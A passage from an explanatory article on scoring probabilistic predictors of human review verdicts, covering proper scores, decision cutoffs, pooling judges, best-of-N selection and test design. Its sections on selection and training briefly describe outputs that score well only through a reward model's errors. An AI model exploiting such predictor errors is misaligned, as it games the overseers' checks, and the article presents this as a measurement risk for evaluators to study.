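| True-rate | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Slightly wrong | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Overcautious | 0.47 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Base-rate | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Overconfident | 0.47 | 2.35 | 4.70 | 1.00 |

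At a cutoff of 0.5%, the team would check every item even with the overconfident predictor, because its 1% is above the cutoff. Separating clear items from contested ones saves money only at cutoffs between 2% and 45%, because outside that range the team should treat all items alike.

The consequences of a mistake can also differ between items. A 2% chance of rejection may justify checking a change to payment software but not a change to a demo. A team can apply different cutoffs to the same probabilities, which it can't do if the model predicts only "approve" or "reject".

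### Proper scores as averages over cutoffs

Even a team that knew every verdict in advance would pay for a check on each item that the reviewer would reject. If that unavoidable cost counts as zero, a needless check costs $C$ and a missed rejection costs $L - C$. Dividing both by $L$ gives the loss at cutoff $c$:

$$\ell_c(r, y) = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } r > c \text{ and the reviewer approves} \\ 1-c & \text{if } r \le c \text{ and the reviewer rejects} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

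*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces this loss model to a 1922 paper on weather warnings. *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) used losses of this kind to connect decisions with scores. With two options, every proper score, apart from technical exceptions, is a weighted total of $\ell_c$ over all cutoffs. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) credits Shuford and colleagues (1966) with an earlier version of this result.

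The proof follows from the arch $H$ that determines each proper score. Written in terms of the predicted probability of rejection, the penalties are $H(r) - rH'(r)$ when the reviewer approves and $H(r) + (1-r)H'(r)$ when the reviewer rejects. Their derivatives are

$$\frac{d}{dr}S(r, \text{approve}) = -rH''(r), \qquad \frac{d}{dr}S(r, \text{reject}) = (1-r)H''(r).$$

The arch bends downwards, so $w(c) = -H''(c)$ is never negative. If a certain and correct prediction has a penalty of zero, integrating gives

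$$S(r, \text{approve}) = \int_0^r c\,w(c)\,dc, \qquad S(r, \text{reject}) = \int_r^1 (1-c)\,w(c)\,dc.$$

A team with a cutoff below $r$ makes a needless check when the reviewer approves, and a team with a cutoff above $r$ misses the rejection when the reviewer rejects. The integrals add up these losses, giving more weight to cutoffs where the arch bends more sharply.

For the Brier score, $w(c) = 2$ at every cutoff, and the integrals are $r^2$ and $(1-r)^2$. For the log loss, $w(c) = 1/(c(1-c))$, and the integrals are $-\ln(1-r)$ and $-\ln r$. The arch for accuracy is two straight lines that meet at one half, so accuracy counts only that cutoff. It suits a team for which a missed rejection is exactly as bad as two checks.

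These weights explain why the coin flip scored better than the overconfident predictor on the log loss but worse on the Brier score. The coin flip leads to better decisions at cutoffs between 1% and 23.5%, and the overconfident predictor does so between 23.5% and 50%. The log loss gives the lower range more weight.

The extra weight that the log loss gives to small probabilities is useful when rejections are rare and costly. Cutoffs between 1% and 2% count about as much in the log loss as cutoffs between 33% and 50%, but about one seventeenth as much in the Brier score. Selten, in a passage that Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, objected that the log score implies "that small differences between small probabilities should be taken very seriously". A team should take those differences seriously when a missed rejection costs a hundred times as much as a check.

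The weights assume a fixed cost for a missed rejection and a varying cost for a check, which Flores and colleagues list as a limitation. If the cost of a check is fixed instead, the weights become $1/(1-c)$ for the log loss and $2c$ for the Brier score. The log loss then gives all low cutoffs about the same weight, while the Brier score gives them almost none.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that Schervish's result assumes people set the best cutoff for their costs. If the predictor is miscalibrated, $C/L$ may not be the best cutoff. A team could instead choose the cutoff that gave the lowest cost on held-out verdicts, which amounts to recalibration. Any cutoff between 6% and 45% would lower the cost of using the overcautious predictor to 0.7.

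### Scoring the cutoffs a team might use

A *Murphy diagram* plots a predictor's average loss at every cutoff. If one predictor's curve is never above another's, that predictor does at least as well on every proper score and for every relative weighting of false positives and false negatives. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that one curve was never above the other when they compared the United States weather agency's solar flare forecasts with the Korean ones. When the curves cross, which predictor is better depends on the weighting.

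A team that knows its costs roughly can average over a range of cutoffs from $a$ to $b$. Flores and colleagues derive a simple formula for this. Let $y$ be 1 for a rejection and 0 for an approval, and let a bar over a number mean moving it to the nearest point between $a$ and $b$. The average loss over the range is the mean, over verdicts, of

$$\frac{(\bar r - y)^2 - (\bar y - y)^2}{2(b-a)}.$$

Their version omits the 2, which doesn't affect rankings. This score is proper but not strictly proper, because differences outside the range don't affect it. For cutoffs between 2.5% and 10%, the true-rate and slightly wrong predictors get the same score, and the overcautious predictor gets a worse one.

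Restricting log loss to a range of cutoffs can reverse a ranking of models on real data. Doctors offer the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk of breast cancer is high enough, but guidelines disagree on whether that means 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four risk models, one of which they had trained with a 2% threshold in mind. That model had the worst overall log loss, 0.193 against about 0.155 for the others. But it had the best restricted log loss on cutoffs between 1.66% and 3%, at 0.0123 against 0.0153.

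Proper scores are uncommon in machine learning. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Among the papers on two-option classifiers, accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences, and fewer than 15% of these papers used proper scores.

Some teams have a fixed number of checks instead of a cost for each one. They only need to know which items are most likely to fail, so their predictor must rank items well but need not be calibrated. If the team in the worked case can check a quarter of its items, it would use the true-rate or slightly wrong predictor to choose contested items and catch 48% of rejections. The base-rate and overconfident predictors give no reason to prefer any item, so the team would catch 25%. The area under the ROC curve measures ranking, but it is a poor guide when the team can decide on each item separately.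 For a calibrated predictor, it also averages losses over cutoffs, with weights that depend on the predictor's probabilities rather than on anyone's costs.

### Combining judges and showing people the numbers

A team with two automated judges must combine their two probabilities before applying a cutoff. Suppose the judges put the chance of rejection at 2% and 10%. Averaging the probabilities gives 6%, averaging the log-odds gives 4.5%, and multiplying the odds gives 0.2%. With a cutoff between 4.5% and 6%, the team checks the item under the first rule and passes it under the other two. Accuracy can't show which rule is best, because all three results are far below 50% and so count as the same prediction.

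Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each rule is correct. Averaging is correct if one of two cases holds and each judge gives the probability of the outcome in one of them. Multiplying the odds is correct if the judges share a prior of 50% and rely on evidence that is independent given the outcome. Two language models trained on similar text probably share much of their evidence, so multiplying their odds would give too extreme a probability.

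A person who sees the probability and decides for themselves may make different choices than an automatic cutoff would produce. Nizri and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity after seeing a forecast of rain. Calibrating the forecasts cut their expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 but barely changed their correlation with people's answers, since correlation is largely insensitive to the scale of the probabilities. The correlation rose when the researchers also adjusted the forecasts for people's tendency to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. The higher correlation doesn't prove that people decided better. But the tendency matters for oversight, because a reviewer who sees a 2% chance of rejection may treat it as higher and check the item anyway.

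Teams can also divide the work by type of question. Singh and colleagues suggest using automated judges for measures on which they agree well with people, such as the efficiency of a conversation, and keeping people involved where judgement depends on context. A probability for each item would let teams divide the work within a measure too, because even a difficult measure has some easy cases.

### Selection and the top of the scale

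Teams also use predictors to choose the best of several outputs, as in best-of-N sampling. This relies on the predictor being accurate on the outputs it rates highest, and such outputs may make up only a tiny part of an ordinary test set. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that generating more candidates can make it easier to find outputs that score well because of a reward model's errors.

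Suppose a predictor gives 1% of outputs a 0.99 chance of approval, but reviewers approve only 60% of that group. It gives all other outputs a 0.90 chance, and reviewers approve 90% of those. The overrated group adds 0.004 to the expected calibration error and 0.012 to the log loss. If a team generates $N$ independent outputs and keeps the one with the highest rating, that output comes from the overrated group with probability $1 - 0.99^N$.

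| Outputs to choose from | Chance of choosing an overrated output | Mean predicted approval | Actual approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.901 | 0.897 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.909 | 0.871 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.957 | 0.710 |
| 500 | 99% | 0.989 | 0.602 |

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a general formula. Let $Q(u)$ be the average quality of outputs at quantile $u$ of the predictor's ratings, where $u = 1$ is the top. The highest of $N$ independent quantiles is below $u$ with probability $u^N$, so the average quality of the chosen output is

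$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

With 64 candidates, about half of the chosen outputs come from the top 1% of ratings. If quality never falls as the rating rises, generating more candidates never hurts. With $N$ candidates, a fault confined to the top fraction $\delta$ of ratings can change the average approval of chosen outputs by at most $1 - (1-\delta)^N$, so it has little effect until $N$ approaches $1/\delta$. A trial with 10 candidates therefore can't show that choosing from 500 is safe.

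The formula depends only on the order of the ratings, so Platt scaling that keeps the order would not help. Isotonic regression would give both groups in the example the same rating, 0.897. The team would then choose at random, which gains nothing from the ratings but is much better than 60%.

Pairwise accuracy can also miss the problem. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, suppose that the scores of correct and incorrect responses follow normal distributions, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct responses score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, the best incorrect response catches up with the best correct one at roughly

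$$N^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

In one example, correct responses have a mean score 1 higher than incorrect ones and a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for incorrect responses is 1.25, a correct response outscores an incorrect one 73% of the time and $N^*$ is about 3,000. If it is 1.5, that rate is still 71%, but $N^*$ is about 7.

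Such failures seem to be uncommon. Gui and colleagues examined 70 combinations of tasks and reward models, with up to 32 candidate responses per prompt, and found few failures at the top of the scale, all in code generation. In separate tests on mathematics problems, correctness did not clearly decline with up to 256 candidates when reward models were given both the question and the answer. When one reward model was given only the answer, correctness on the harder set of problems peaked at 4 candidates and was six percentage points lower at 256. Checking the top ratings predicted where limiting the number of candidates would help, but ordinary ranking accuracy predicted this about as well. The target in these tests was correctness, and reward models might fail more or less often at predicting approval.

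### When calibration survives selection

A fully calibrated predictor stays calibrated on the outputs a team chooses if the candidates are independent and the team chooses by predicted probability alone. The other candidates' probabilities add no information about a chosen output's verdict beyond that output's own probability. Reviewers therefore still approve a share $s$ of the chosen outputs with a stated approval probability of $s$.

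Independence can fail when all the candidates answer one prompt. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and reviewers approve 80% of responses to easy prompts and 40% of responses to hard ones. A predictor gives a high rating to 90% of responses to easy prompts and 10% of responses to hard ones, at random within each kind. It is calibrated overall if the high rating is 0.76 and the low one is 0.44. But if the highest-rated of ten responses to each prompt is chosen, a hard prompt has a 65% chance of producing at least one response with a high rating. Reviewers then approve only 64% of the chosen responses rated 0.76. A tester should therefore check calibration on outputs chosen in the same way as in actual use.

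Raw measurements don't have the protection that calibrated predictions have. In the worked case, if all five reviewers on a panel approve an item, a sixth approves it 95.7% of the time rather than 100%. This is the *winner's curse*, in which the candidate with the best measurement tends to be one whose errors were favourable. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the average overstatement, for a fresh set of test data, as

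$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the average number of standard deviations by which the best of $K$ candidates exceeds the mean. For ten normally distributed candidates, $\kappa_K$ is about 1.54. If $\sigma$ is two percentage points and half the variance is real, the winner's measured gain is about 1.5 points too high.

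Training a system against a predictor is riskier than selecting with it, because training changes which outputs the system produces. If training raised the share of overrated outputs in the earlier example from 1% to 30%, their contribution to calibration error would rise from 0.004 to 0.117. The trained system could also produce outputs unlike any that reviewers had judged. The developer then needs new verdicts on its outputs.

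A related mistake is to estimate a policy's benefit from the same predictions used to build it. Passing everything costs 0.2 per item according to the overconfident predictor's probabilities, but it actually costs 4.7. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that this can happen even with accurate, well-calibrated models, because a new policy applies them to a different mix of cases. In their simulation of assigning refugees to cities, no policy could raise employment, but the usual evaluation method still reported gains of around 60%. Of the 55 papers they surveyed in one management journal, 53 used predictive models to evaluate policies in this way.

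### A test procedure

Before seeing any results, the tester should decide whose verdicts count, whether the predictor should forecast one reviewer or a panel, how long reviewers have, and what range of costs is plausible. A tester who changes any of these afterwards can easily pick the version that makes a preferred model look good.

Next, the tester should hold out both people and items. If the predictor will face new reviewers, none of the test reviewers should appear in the training data, and recalibration needs a separate set of verdicts. Holding out whole types of task also helps. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, did this with language models as the choosers instead of people. Models fitted to the language models' choices in one social dilemma kept some predictive value in others,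 but preferences estimated from standard choice tests did not consistently predict behaviour in the dilemmas.

Once a team uses the predictor, it gets verdicts only on the items it checks, so it should also check a random share of the items it would otherwise pass. If that share is 5%, each of these verdicts counts 20 times in the averages, to account for the items nobody checked. With the true-rate predictor, the extra checks would raise the mean cost from 0.70 to 0.715.

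The report should compare the predictor's log loss and accuracy with those of the base-rate predictor and with estimates of the best possible values. The slightly wrong predictor has a log loss of 0.403, compared with 0.545 for the base-rate predictor and an estimated best of 0.393. Its accuracy is 71.5%, compared with 76.5% for both the base-rate predictor and the estimated best. Its probabilities are therefore nearly as good as possible, even though its top guesses are worse than always guessing "approve". If the costs are known, the report should also give the mean cost at the planned cutoff and at a few nearby cutoffs.

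Calibration deserves closest attention where errors would change decisions:

- *Near the cutoff.* It takes roughly 150 verdicts on items with a predicted rejection rate of about 5% to detect a true rate of 10%. A random sample may contain few such items, so the tester should look for more of them.
- *In subgroups.* A 2% rejection rate on clear items could be an average of 1% on most of them and 11% on one item in ten. The team should check that tenth, although the predictor looks calibrated overall.
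- *On selected outputs.* In the earlier example, ten verdicts on the top-rated 1% would contain about four rejections, when the predictor implies 0.1. A random sample would need about 1,000 verdicts to include ten from that group.

To compare two predictors, the tester should score both on the same verdicts and average the differences in score. The earlier figure of about 800 verdicts for telling the true-rate predictor from the slightly wrong one is for this paired comparison. Using a separate random sample for each predictor would require about 19,000 verdicts per predictor, because chance differences between the samples would otherwise hide the small difference in skill.

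Larger differences between predictors take far fewer verdicts to detect. On a contested item, the overconfident predictor's loss is 0.59 lower than the true-rate predictor's if the reviewer approves and 3.81 higher if they reject. The difference averages 1.39, with a standard deviation of 2.19, so about 10 contested verdicts separate the two predictors by two standard errors. With the usual mixture of items, it takes about 24. The normal approximation is rough in samples this small, so a careful tester would collect more. Comparing the predictors' accuracy would not separate them, however many verdicts the tester collected.

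These counts assume independent verdicts. If several verdicts come from one person or concern one item, the standard error has to allow for both kinds of grouping. Let $d$ be the difference in loss on one verdict, $\bar d$ its average and $n$ the number of verdicts. If each person judges an item at most once, a common estimate of the variance of $\bar d$ is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[\sum_{\text{items}}\Big(\sum (d - \bar d)\Big)^2 + \sum_{\text{people}}\Big(\sum (d - \bar d)\Big)^2 - \sum_{\text{verdicts}}(d - \bar d)^2\right],$$

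where the inner sums run over all verdicts on one item or by one person. The last term removes variation that the first two count twice. The estimate is unreliable with only a few people or items.

A small panel can reverse the comparison between two predictors. In the earlier example, half the reviewers are lenient and approve 85% of contested items, and half are strict and approve 25%. If a panel of five has two or fewer lenient members, it approves at most 49% of contested items on average, and the slightly wrong predictor gets the better log loss. This happens with half of all randomly drawn panels. Giving the same five people thousands more items would only make the wrong result look more certain, so the tester needs more reviewers.
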